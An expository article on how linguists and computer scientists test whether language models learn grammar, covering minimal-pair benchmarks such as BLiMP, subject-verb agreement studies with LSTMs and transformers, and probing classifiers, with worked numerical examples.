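# Observational and constructive evidence for what language models encode: the logic and limits of probing studies

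## Two ways to find out what a language model has learned

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most current models are trained to predict the next word in a passage from the words before it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more probable. The models are not given a grammar, yet they write mostly grammatical sentences. For about a decade, linguists and computer scientists have been trying to work out whether the models learn something like the rules in a grammar book or a large stock of habits that usually give the same results. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax, the way words combine into sentences, in a single family of models.

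Researchers can observe what a model does with text, or they can build a tool to test it, such as a classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. Good results from either approach don't prove that the model uses grammar, because a model can get sentences right by a method that has little to do with grammar, and its internal states can contain grammatical information that it doesn't use.

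### From words to probabilities

A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" must continue with "are", not "is", because its subject is "keys". The noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but singular, and linguists call such a noun an attractor. Kulmizev and Nivre (2022), in *Schrödinger's tree*, use this sentence to explain the standard test. A researcher gives the model the opening words, C, and the model passes if P(are | C) > P(is | C). The two completed sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the feature under test and only one is grammatical.

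To produce those probabilities, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention mixes a weighted share of information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a further step transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called an activation, hidden state or representation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token, "cabinet", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "are" and "is". The plural of "keys" can therefore affect the verb only if attention moves that information from the position of "keys" to that of "cabinet".

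Some models work slightly differently. BERT, for example, fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, though its structure is otherwise much the same. Google released BERT in 2018, and it accounts for 30% of the results in the review by Graichen and colleagues.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a model picks the correct verb form, "are", here and does as well in thousands of similar sentences. People will say it "knows" subject-verb agreement, and they may mean any of four things.

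They may mean only that the model *behaves* as if it followed the rule, giving higher probability to the correct form over some set of sentences. That doesn't show how the model does it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi's argument that language models amount to a theory of language, offers a simple alternative to the real rule, in which the verb agrees with the leftmost noun. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The keys to the cabinet are". It would also get a perfect score on the agreement sentences in BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs, where the subject and verb are adjacent in two thirds of the cases. It would fail on a sentence like "Behind the cabinets the key is". More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs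 and compute them in radically different ways.

Or they may mean that the model *encodes* the relevant property, here whether the subject is singular or plural. A property is encoded if a probe can recover it from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property while the model stays fixed. The claim means little without the kind of probe and the baseline it is relative to. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have described what probes measure as "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms precisely.

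The claim that the model *uses* the property is causal. It means that the property helps produce the output, so changing it changes the output in the predicted way. If a researcher switched the number information at "cabinet" from plural to singular and left everything else alone, a model that uses this information should become more likely to predict "is".

The claim that the model has *learned the rule* is the strongest of the four and the hardest to define. A reasonable reading is that training has produced a general procedure that tracks the subject and makes the verb agree with it, whatever words the sentence contains. Evidence about behaviour, encoding and use is relevant to this claim, but none of the three is enough to settle it alone. Even a model that has learned the rule has learned only a small part of grammar. Kulmizev and Nivre class agreement as a coding property, which is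 an outward mark of a sentence's underlying structure, like word order, case endings and function words. Perfect agreement shows that a model is sensitive to one such mark. In English the choice is usually between two verb forms, so random guessing would be right half the time.

A probe can recover information that a model does not use, and it can miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on transformers that count objects in images. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but swapping in activations from elsewhere no longer affected the model's answer. At middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. These models processed images rather than sentences, so the results are not direct evidence about agreement,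 but they show that the transformer architecture permits both mismatches.

### Observational and constructive evidence

From here on, *observational evidence* means the probabilities and outputs a trained model produces from the text it is given, without researchers building anything from the model or changing anything inside it. *Constructive evidence* is what researchers learn by building something, such as a probe, an altered activation, a model trained on chosen data, or a network whose weights they set by hand.

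"Observational" and "constructive" are not a standard pair of terms. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) sorts the research into behavioural, probing and interventional studies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) places methods on a spectrum from observational ones, which analyse a model's representations without manipulating them, to interventional ones, which disturb parts of the model to find out what causes what. It puts probing on the observational side. Graichen and colleagues use "observational" in the same way when they complain that 81% of the research is purely observational. The term is narrower here and covers only studies in which researchers neither change the model nor build an instrument to read it.

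| Kind of study | What researchers build | What they change | Label here | Label in the observational/interventional split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" | Test sentences only | Nothing | Observational | Observational |
| Probing | A classifier | Nothing | Constructive | Observational |
| Altering an activation | A modified internal state | The model's state during one run | Constructive | Interventional |
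| Training on edited text | A new model | The training data | Constructive | Does not fit neatly |

The distinction matters because a probe is an extra trained component with abilities of its own. A model's preference for "are" over "is" certainly comes from the model, but when a probe correctly predicts "plural", the result may partly depend on what the probe itself learned in training.

A probe's evidence is constructive because researchers build a decoder, but it is still correlational rather than causal because they change nothing in the model. Belinkov explains that researchers train the model once, take activations from it, and then train the probe separately on those activations. The model's original task plays no part in training the probe, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed the information for that task.

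A behavioural study is observational even when researchers write its minimal pairs by hand or generate them from templates, because the evidence is still the response of an unmodified model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also uses minimal pairs to measure what models have learned, but it is constructive because it trains new models on altered data. The study ranked every sentence in a training corpus by its estimated influence on the model's grammatical preferences, excluded the sentences that directly display the phenomenon in question, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For all 15 phenomena, new models trained without those 60,000 sentences did worse on held-out tests than models trained without a matched random group.

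### Does it, can it, does it need to?

Some disagreements about what models know come from people answering different questions. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish three. Let M be a model, D the data it trains on, T the task it trains for, and A an aspect of syntax such as agreement:

1. Does M learn A when it trains on D to perform T, and to what degree?
2. Can M learn A under those conditions?
3. Does M need to learn A in order to perform T?

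Only the "does" question can be tested directly. Researchers can only train particular models and examine them, so evidence about what a model can learn has to come from what those models do learn. Kulmizev and Nivre's example is a 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues, which tested whether an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, can learn agreement. The results were largely negative when the LSTM was trained to predict the next word in plain text, but positive when it was trained on sentences labelled for the agreement decision itself. The positive result showed that an LSTM can learn the dependency from labelled examples, while the negative result meant only that there was no evidence yet that it can do so from plain text. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got good results from LSTMs trained on plain text alone.

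"Can" asserts that at least one case exists, so a single sound case proves it. To disprove it, a researcher would have to rule out every other network size, corpus, training schedule and test, and no pile of failures does that. (Repeated failures under varied conditions may still make success look unlikely, which is often what people want to know in practice.)

The logic reverses for the claim that a model needs A to perform T well. This claim covers every case, so one model that performs T well without A refutes it, and any number of models that have A and perform well leave it unproven. The claim also raises the causal question of whether A affects performance on T. Kulmizev and Nivre discuss work by Glavaš and Vulić, who trained language models to parse sentences, or work out their structure, before training them on language-understanding tasks. The parsing training brought negligible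 gains. To infer from this that the tasks do not require syntax, we must assume that the models had learned some syntax and that this knowledge affected what they did on the tasks. A substantial gain would have shown that syntax can help, but not that it is necessary.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats large language models as an existence proof that statistical learners can pick up syntactic rules without an innate grammar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* denies that the models' successes prove this, for two reasons. First, a test that models can pass by using shortcuts cannot distinguish success from failure. Second, systems can do the same thing by different means, as digital and analogue clocks do, so a model's success is no evidence that people work the same way. On this view, failures are more informative, because a model that fails to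 behave as people do is a poor model of human language, at least under that training.

The clock argument seems right about human minds but irrelevant to whether a network can learn agreement, since a network that learns it by an inhuman route has still learned it. The shortcut argument is more serious because it casts doubt on whether the network succeeded at all. But the remedy is better tests, and one sound success is still stronger evidence about what a network can learn than many failures.

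Baroni (2021) argues in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* that neural networks are not blank slates. He cites an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained four kinds of network on four examples, such as "aabaa" → "b" and "bbabb" → "a". The examples fit two rules equally well: output the middle letter, or output the third letter. Given a longer string such as "aaabaaa", for which the rules give different outputs, transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly favoured the middle letter, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks favoured the third. Since the training data were identical, the difference came from the architecture. So when a transformer learns a linguistic pattern from data, this shows that the pattern can be learned by a learner with a transformer's biases, but not necessarily by one with different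 biases.

### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe is also an existence proof. Let f_l(x) be the activations that a model f computes at layer l for a text x, and let z be the property of interest, here the grammatical number of the subject. Researchers choose a family of probes, such as linear classifiers, which can only weight and add up the entries of a vector. The probe succeeds if training finds a member of the family, g, whose output g(f_l(x)) matches z on new sentences more often than a baseline does. The family then contains a working decoder, so information about z is present at layer l in a form that this kind of decoder can read.

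If the probe works at the token "cabinet", and "cabinet" itself gives no hint of the subject's number in the test sentences, then information about "keys" must have reached the activations at that position. But training may not have put it there. Belinkov notes that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, so anyone who wants to say that the model *learned* to encode number has to compare it with an untrained one.

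The existence of a decoder also does not show that the model contains anything that does the same job. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, then testing those hypotheses with causal experiments. Published results give some reason for this caution. Of 147 probing-based studies that Graichen and colleagues examined, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though publication bias may have inflated that rate. The success rate hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, whereas models clearly perform better on some phenomena than on others. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) directly compared probing results with models' performance on grammatical tests and found that the probing results fail to explain that performance.

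A failed probe proves less than a successful one, because the family may contain a decoder that training did not find, and a richer family, a different layer or more labelled sentences may reveal one. Low accuracy therefore does not show that the property is absent, though researchers have sometimes taken it to.

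## What a model's behaviour on text can show

To test whether a model follows a rule of grammar, researchers usually start by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences in a minimal pair. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes this test as the most common way to evaluate the syntactic abilities of language models.

### Scoring a pair of sentences

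A model that reads from left to right gives every token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole sentence. The product is tiny even for ordinary sentences, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a sentence s made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ:

log P(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Here is one agreement pair with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

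| Tokens | "The keys to the cabinet are here." | "The keys to the cabinet is here." |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −22.00 | −22.00 |
| are / is | −2.12 (12%) | −3.51 (3%) |
| here | −4.61 (1%) | −4.83 (0.8%) |
| full stop | −0.92 (40%) | −0.92 (40%) |
| Total | −29.65 | −31.26 |

Both sentences open with the same words, so the probabilities of those words cancel out. The log probability of the grammatical sentence is 1.61 higher, which makes it five times as probable as the other. Both sentences are very improbable, but the test uses only the difference in log probability.

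A model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. It ignores the margin, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), a collection of pairs in 101 languages, therefore reports the average margin separately and calls it the model's certainty.

In the example, most of the margin comes from the verb, but 0.22 of it comes from "here", and a later word can decide the result. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) discusses the sentence "The cats are numerous". The word "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is", so the grammatical sentence can score higher even if the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats". Comparing only P(are | C) and P(is | C), as in the test described earlier, avoids this problem, but it works only if the two sentences first differ at the verb and the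 verb is enough to settle which is grammatical. When Warstadt and colleagues tried both methods on the same material, the averages were similar, though one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement when they scored full sentences.

Either way, the two sentences must match in everything else that affects probability, such as length and how common the words are. (Whether probability can stand in for grammaticality even then is disputed.)

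### How a negative result became a positive one

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, designed the test that much of this research still follows. They collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia, along with the words before each one, and reserved 90% of them for testing so that they would have enough of the rare, difficult cases. They trained a small LSTM to predict from the preceding words whether each verb should be singular or plural, and it was wrong only 0.83% of the time.

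That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second network that saw only the common nouns in each sentence was wrong just 4.2% of the time. Most sentences are short, the subject is often beside the verb, and roughly 95% of cases can be solved using only the nouns and their order. Linzen and colleagues therefore sorted the test sentences by their attractors, nouns like "cabinet" in the earlier example.

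When the last noun before the verb is an attractor, making the verb agree with the most recent noun always gives the wrong form. The full network's error rate on these sentences was about 6%, against 46% for the network that saw only common nouns. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, and the noun-only networks' reached 84%. The full network had clearly learned something about structure, but it relied heavily on function words. In sentences with one attractor inside a relative clause, such as "The landmarks that this article lists here are", its error rate was 9.9%, rising to 25% when the word "that" was left out.

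The results above came from a network trained on the right answers. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM of the same size only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. This model was wrong 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, so the attractors were biasing it towards the wrong form. A much larger model from Google, with almost 2,000 times as many parameters (adjustable weights), did little better. With a single attractor, its error rate rose to 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for the small language model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to learn agreement.

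Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), including Linzen, got the opposite result with the same family of networks in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They also wanted to fix a weakness in the earlier test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without identifying the subject.

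Their solution was to remove the meaning. They took sentences with at least three words between the two words that must agree, and replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The second verb must still be singular, but nothing about shuttles or insurance helps to predict that. They compared LSTMs with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. These are the percentages correct:

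| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| 5-gram model, nonsense sentences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who did the same task scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones. Their accuracy fell about as much as the LSTM's, so the LSTM's drop is not in itself a sign that it lacked the rule.

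The English result is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from 41 original sentences and two constructions, and averaging the two hides opposite changes in accuracy. For a subject and verb with a clause between them, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on the nonsense ones. For two verbs joined by a conjunction, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because swapping the words removed some ambiguous words. So in the first construction, which is the closer of the two to the classic test, the model depended a good deal on meaning or familiar word combinations.

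Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on sentences from the 2016 test set. It far outperformed the earlier language models and came close to the network trained on the answers. They attributed the improvement to careful tuning. They had trained 68 versions of the LSTM per language, with different sizes and training settings, and the versions that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on agreement. They did not establish which differences from the 2016 models mattered most. Size alone can't explain the improvement, since Google's model was far larger and did badly.

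### BLiMP and the results since

Agreement is only one part of grammar. To cover more of it, Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Each set tests one specific contrast, and the sets fall into 12 broader categories. A program fills in sentence templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Besides agreement, the categories include:

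- Binding, which governs what a pronoun can refer to. "Carlos said that Lori helped him" is fine, but "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is not.
- Quantifiers, such as "fewer than six" and "at most six". "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable, and "No boy knew at most six guys" is supposed not to be.
- Negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar setting. "The truck has ever tipped over" is ungrammatical.
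- Islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. One pair contrasts "Which bikes is John fixing?" with "Which is John fixing bikes?"

About 20 people judged each of five pairs from every set to check the labels. Their majority judgment matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, scored 81.5% overall. It was close to individual people on subject-verb agreement (89.0% against 90.9%) but well behind on quantifiers (71.3% against 86.6%) and islands (70.6% against 84.9%). But its accuracy on agreement dropped by 22 points when an attractor came between subject and verb.

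Later transformers have done better, with much the same pattern of strengths. In a review of 3,074 individual results, Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from 25 articles. Median accuracy was above 85% in every agreement category and below 75% for binding, quantifiers, islands, negative polarity items and argument structure (which nouns and phrases a verb can take). The best model matched or beat the human score in seven of the 11 categories they compared. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. The reviewers read this as a sign of general syntactic ability, but larger models and those trained on more text also scored higher, so the common factor might be that some models predict text better.

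The evidence is also narrow. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the review's results, and 69% of all its articles test only English. Outside BLiMP, the reviewers analysed 1,557 accuracy scores in 113 languages and found that accuracy fell by about seven points with each step down a scale that ranks languages by how much digital material they have. That breadth depends partly on a single study, MultiBLiMP, which supplied 77% of the results on agreement. A claim like "language models know agreement" is best supported for BERT-like models and for English.

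The review's search ended in July 2025, and more recent tests of open-weight models suggest that some of the weak spots are shrinking. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items. One of its analyses keeps only the 4,356 pairs, in 33 languages, that a 5-gram model gets wrong, so short word sequences can't explain the scores. On these pairs, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 95.0% in Czech and 99.0% in Catalan, while the one-billion-parameter version scored 68.8% and 90.7%.

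Models still struggle with meaning, at least in some tests. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a Quebec French benchmark, the 77 open models tested had mastered common, regular rules but did worse when related words were far apart. They consistently failed when the choice depended on a deeper understanding of meaning.

### What a high score leaves open

BLiMP has an example of models getting answers right without having learned the rule. Four of its sets test sentences with "that" or a question word, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" stands for the missing object, or gap, after "find". A model that had learned how the question word and the gap are connected should reject a sentence that lacks a required gap, and also one that has a gap where none is allowed. Warstadt and colleagues found that every model more or less succeeded on the first kind of error and failed on the second.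 Anyone who looked only at the successful sets would have wrongly concluded that the models had learned the rule.

Even uniformly good accuracy scores are weak evidence of how a model is organised. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, identified the units (individual entries in the activations) that responded most strongly to each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts in seven open models. Contrasts testing agreement between a determiner and a noun ("that chair", "those chairs") shared 69% of their top units on average. Contrasts testing quantifiers shared very few, although BLiMP groups them under one heading. Accuracy scores alone could not have shown this difference.

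The choice of words can also inflate a score. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of sentences, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for having little structural variety and often producing implausible sentences. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that although a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, both members of a pair are equally odd, so the oddness should cancel out. That is a reasonable answer on plausibility, but it doesn't address variety, because a thousand pairs from one template all test the same structure.

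The number of verbs matters too. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, pointed out that agreement tests tended to use a small set chosen by hand. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives these probabilities, and that no other verbs exist:

| Verb | Plural form (correct) | Singular form (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.60 | is: 0.15 |
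| exist | exist: 0.10 | exists: 0.15 |

A test that uses only "be" gives the model a perfect score. Newman and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One gives every verb in a long list equal weight and counts how often the correct form beats the incorrect one. Here that is one verb out of two, or 0.5. The other adds up the probability of all the correct forms and divides it by the total probability of correct and incorrect forms together:

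Σ P(correct form | C) / Σ [P(correct form | C) + P(incorrect form | C)]

The probability-weighted score here is 0.70, which is the chance that the model will produce a correct form if it produces one of these verbs. This score is the better guide to how grammatical the model's own writing will be, while the equal-weight score is the better measure of whether the model has a rule that works for any verb.

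One version of BERT scored 0.90 on the usual test with BLiMP's agreement templates. With a list of 980 verbs, its equal-weight score was 0.73 and its probability-weighted score was 0.81. The gap was wider when the verb was in a subordinate clause, as in "The banker said the officers smile", where the usual score was 0.89 and the equal-weight score was 0.67. Across the four models tested, scores fell by as much as 40% on verbs to which the models gave low probability. Some of GPT-2's apparent errors may not be errors, since "The officer experience" could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming". All four models date from 2018 or 2019, so the gap may be smaller in newer models. But one would expect this sort of pattern if the models had learned agreement partly verb by verb.

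Averages over ordinary text have the opposite problem, because difficult constructions are rare in it. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, describe an earlier comparison in which an LSTM had learned more robust syntax than a network based on attention alone. The LSTM didn't predict text better overall, because too few sentences depended on that syntax. Marvin and Linzen used templates to write sentences with the difficult constructions instead of relying on a corpus. This gave them enough examples, though the sentences were less natural.

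### Asking the model for a judgement

A more obvious way to find out whether a model classes a sentence as grammatical is to ask it. The answer is still observational evidence, but it measures something different from the probability the model assigns to the sentence.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct measurement of probabilities with prompting in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. To test agreement, the direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted method puts those words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compares their probabilities at the end of the question. In other tests, they asked the models whether a single sentence was good English, or which of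 two sentences was better.

Reading a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than prompting it with a question. The further the question was from simple next-word prediction, the less the two methods agreed. Models that performed above chance were better at judging sentences when they were given both sentences of a pair together than when they were given each one separately.

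The likely reason is that a prompt tests two abilities at once. The model must distinguish good sentences from bad ones and report the distinction when asked. If it fails, researchers can't tell which ability is missing. Hu and Levy therefore argue that negative results from prompts are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule, which weakens several well-known claims about what models cannot do. They suggest that a model's sentence probabilities naturally correspond to what linguists call competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, and that its answers to prompts correspond to performance. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using a wider set of questions, including one about which sentence the model itself would be more likely to produce.

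Success with prompts also needs careful interpretation. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that adding an explanation of the relevant grammar to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BLiMP's negative polarity items from 73.3% to 98.7%. The model's weights had not changed, so the lower score badly underestimated what it could do with help. But the higher score measures its ability to apply a rule explained in the prompt, which is not evidence that it follows the rule when it writes.

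Newer models are good enough at these judgements to expose a problem with the benchmark. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the more natural sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs that people had also judged. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But in 19 of the pairs, no more than half of the human judges had chosen the sentence that BLiMP counts as correct. They split evenly, for example, between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". The models caught only 9% to 20% of these disputed labels, whereas a single human judge caught 47%. These rates are uncertain because there were only 19 disputed pairs, but a model that scored 100% on BLiMP would still sometimes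 disagree with English speakers.

Tang and Qu also measured sentence probabilities in ten smaller open models, using both BLiMP and the Quebec French pairs. They looked at pairs whose labels people supported and had Gemini rate each sentence separately. Where Gemini did not rate the intended sentence higher, the open models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower than on the other pairs. So a prompted judgement from one model carries information about the probabilities in others, and different models share some of their mistakes. Using a model to clean up a benchmark therefore removes many valid pairs that models are more likely to get wrong. Here, this filtering raised the open models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random left them unchanged.

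Outside researchers can study many commercial models, including some of the most widely used, only by prompting them, which gives the least direct kind of evidence. The companies usually keep the weights private, and often the probabilities too. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Outsiders also can't use probing or intervention, because both need the model's activations. Even the prompted results may be hard to repeat, since a company can change a model without changing its name.

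### The case for behavioural tests

Testing behaviour is still the only direct way to find out what a model does. To find out whether it will write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", researchers can read its probabilities at that point, and no discovery about its activations could change the answer. A minimal-pair test also adds nothing to the model, which is partly why Warstadt and colleagues chose the method. The main alternative, a collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, required researchers to train a classifier on the labels first.

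Behavioural tests can also rule out some explanations of how a model works. A model that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun will fail on every sentence where that noun is an attractor. One that relies on which things usually bark will do badly on nonsense sentences, and one that has memorised the forms of common verbs will make mistakes on rare ones. With each control that a model passes, fewer explanations of its success remain. Tests can never narrow these down to exactly one, because someone can always think of another shortcut that fits the sentences tested so far, but a shortcut that gives the right answer with several attractors, meaningless content and unfamiliar verbs has to be similar to the real rule.

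Studies of a model's internal workings also need behavioural evidence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the units they had found mattered by switching them off and counting how many minimal pairs the model still got right.

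## How a probe is built and what it has found

A minimal-pair test can show that a model prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but not whether its activations at "cabinet" contain the number of "keys". To find that out, researchers train a probe. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Collect sentences and label each one with its value for that property.
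3. Run the sentences through the model without changing its weights.
4. Save the activations at a chosen token and layer.
5. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations.
6. Test the classifier on sentences that it did not see in training.

The last step needs care, because a probe can do well on new sentences by memorizing which words went with which label. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, probed for an unusual English pattern in which a noun repeats around "to", as in "day to day" and "face to face". The same sequence can occur by accident, as in "sticking plastic to plastic". They labelled examples of both kinds and trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT, using the activation at "to". No noun appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so memorizing that "day" usually belongs to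 the pattern would not help the probe.

By the fifth layer, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. A classifier given only a vector for the noun, the same in every sentence, was right about 68% of the time, so the noun's meaning explains only part of the probe's success. Scivetti and Schneider then scrambled some of the test sentences, turning "Go room to room" into "Go to room room", and ran the probes on them without retraining. Probes on the first three layers often still accepted the scrambled versions, apparently because the right words were there, while probes on later layers mostly rejected them.

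### Two linear probes

The simplest probes are linear. Let h be the activation and w a list of weights, one for each number in h, and write w·h for the weighted sum of those numbers. A logistic probe turns the sum into a probability:

P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here b is a constant that shifts the boundary between the two classes. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe predicts "plural" when the probability is above 50%, which happens when w·h + b is above zero.

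A mass-mean probe needs no such training. Researchers average the activations for plural subjects, average those for singular subjects, and subtract:

w = μ_plural − μ_singular

The probe answers "plural" when w·(h − m) is above zero, where m is the point halfway between the two averages.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), but two are enough to show how the probes work. Suppose that eight training sentences give these activations at the word before the verb:

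| Subject | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | (1, 0), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 6) | (2.5, 3) |
| Plural | (3, 0), (4, 2), (5, 4), (6, 6) | (4.5, 3) |

The difference between the averages is (2, 0) and the halfway point is (3.5, 3). The mass-mean probe therefore uses only the first number and predicts "plural" whenever it is above 3.5. It misclassifies two of the eight, the singular (4, 6) and the plural (3, 0).

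Training a logistic probe on the same data could produce w = (2, −1) and b = −4. For the singular (4, 6), the sum is 2×4 − 6 − 4 = −2. The sum is also −2 for every other singular sentence and +2 for every plural one. These sums give "plural" probabilities of 12% and 88%, so this probe classifies all eight sentences correctly. The two probes can disagree about a new sentence. If its activation is (4, 5), the mass-mean probe classifies it as plural, while the logistic probe gives "plural" a probability of only 27%.

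The second number has the same average in both groups, so it is useless on its own for telling them apart. But within each group it rises with the first number, perhaps because both are higher in longer sentences, and the logistic probe subtracts it to cancel out that shared variation. This makes the weights hard to interpret. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describe studies that rank a model's units by the size of their weights in a linear probe to find which ones encode a property. In the example, that method would rate the second unit half as important as the first, although the second unit contains no information about grammatical number by itself.

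Logistic probes are usually more accurate when the two groups are stretched out and overlap, as they do here. Mass-mean probes have less freedom to fit chance patterns in the training sentences, because they depend only on the average of each group.

### Reading a whole tree

Syntax includes how the words in a sentence connect, which a single label like "plural" doesn't capture. A dependency tree represents these connections by linking every word except one, the root, to another word called its head. In Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, the root of "Keys to cabinets vanish" is "vanish". "Keys" links to "vanish", "cabinets" links to "keys", and "to" links to "cabinets". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, so "to" and "vanish" are three apart.

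Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the activations of BERT and ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs. Their structural probe is a matrix B, which maps each word's activation to a new vector. They trained B so that the squared distance between two mapped vectors came as close as possible to the distance between the words in the tree. In symbols, with |s| for the number of words in sentence s, they chose B to minimise

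Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_tree(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, as geometry would suggest. If every link in a tree is a step of length one at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances cannot exactly match a tree in which any word has three or more links.

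Here are the true distances for the example sentence, with invented distances from a probe:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| to, cabinets | 1 | 0.9 |
| cabinets, vanish | 2 | 1.1 |
| keys, vanish | 1 | 1.2 |
| keys, cabinets | 1 | 1.3 |
| keys, to | 2 | 1.8 |
| to, vanish | 3 | 2.6 |

The errors add up to 2.1. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 4², so this sentence adds about 0.26 to the total that training minimizes.

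To turn the distances into a tree, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. In the example, this links "to" with "cabinets", "cabinets" with "vanish", and "keys" with "vanish". These links connect all four words, so the procedure leaves out the correct link between "keys" and "cabinets", which would close a loop.

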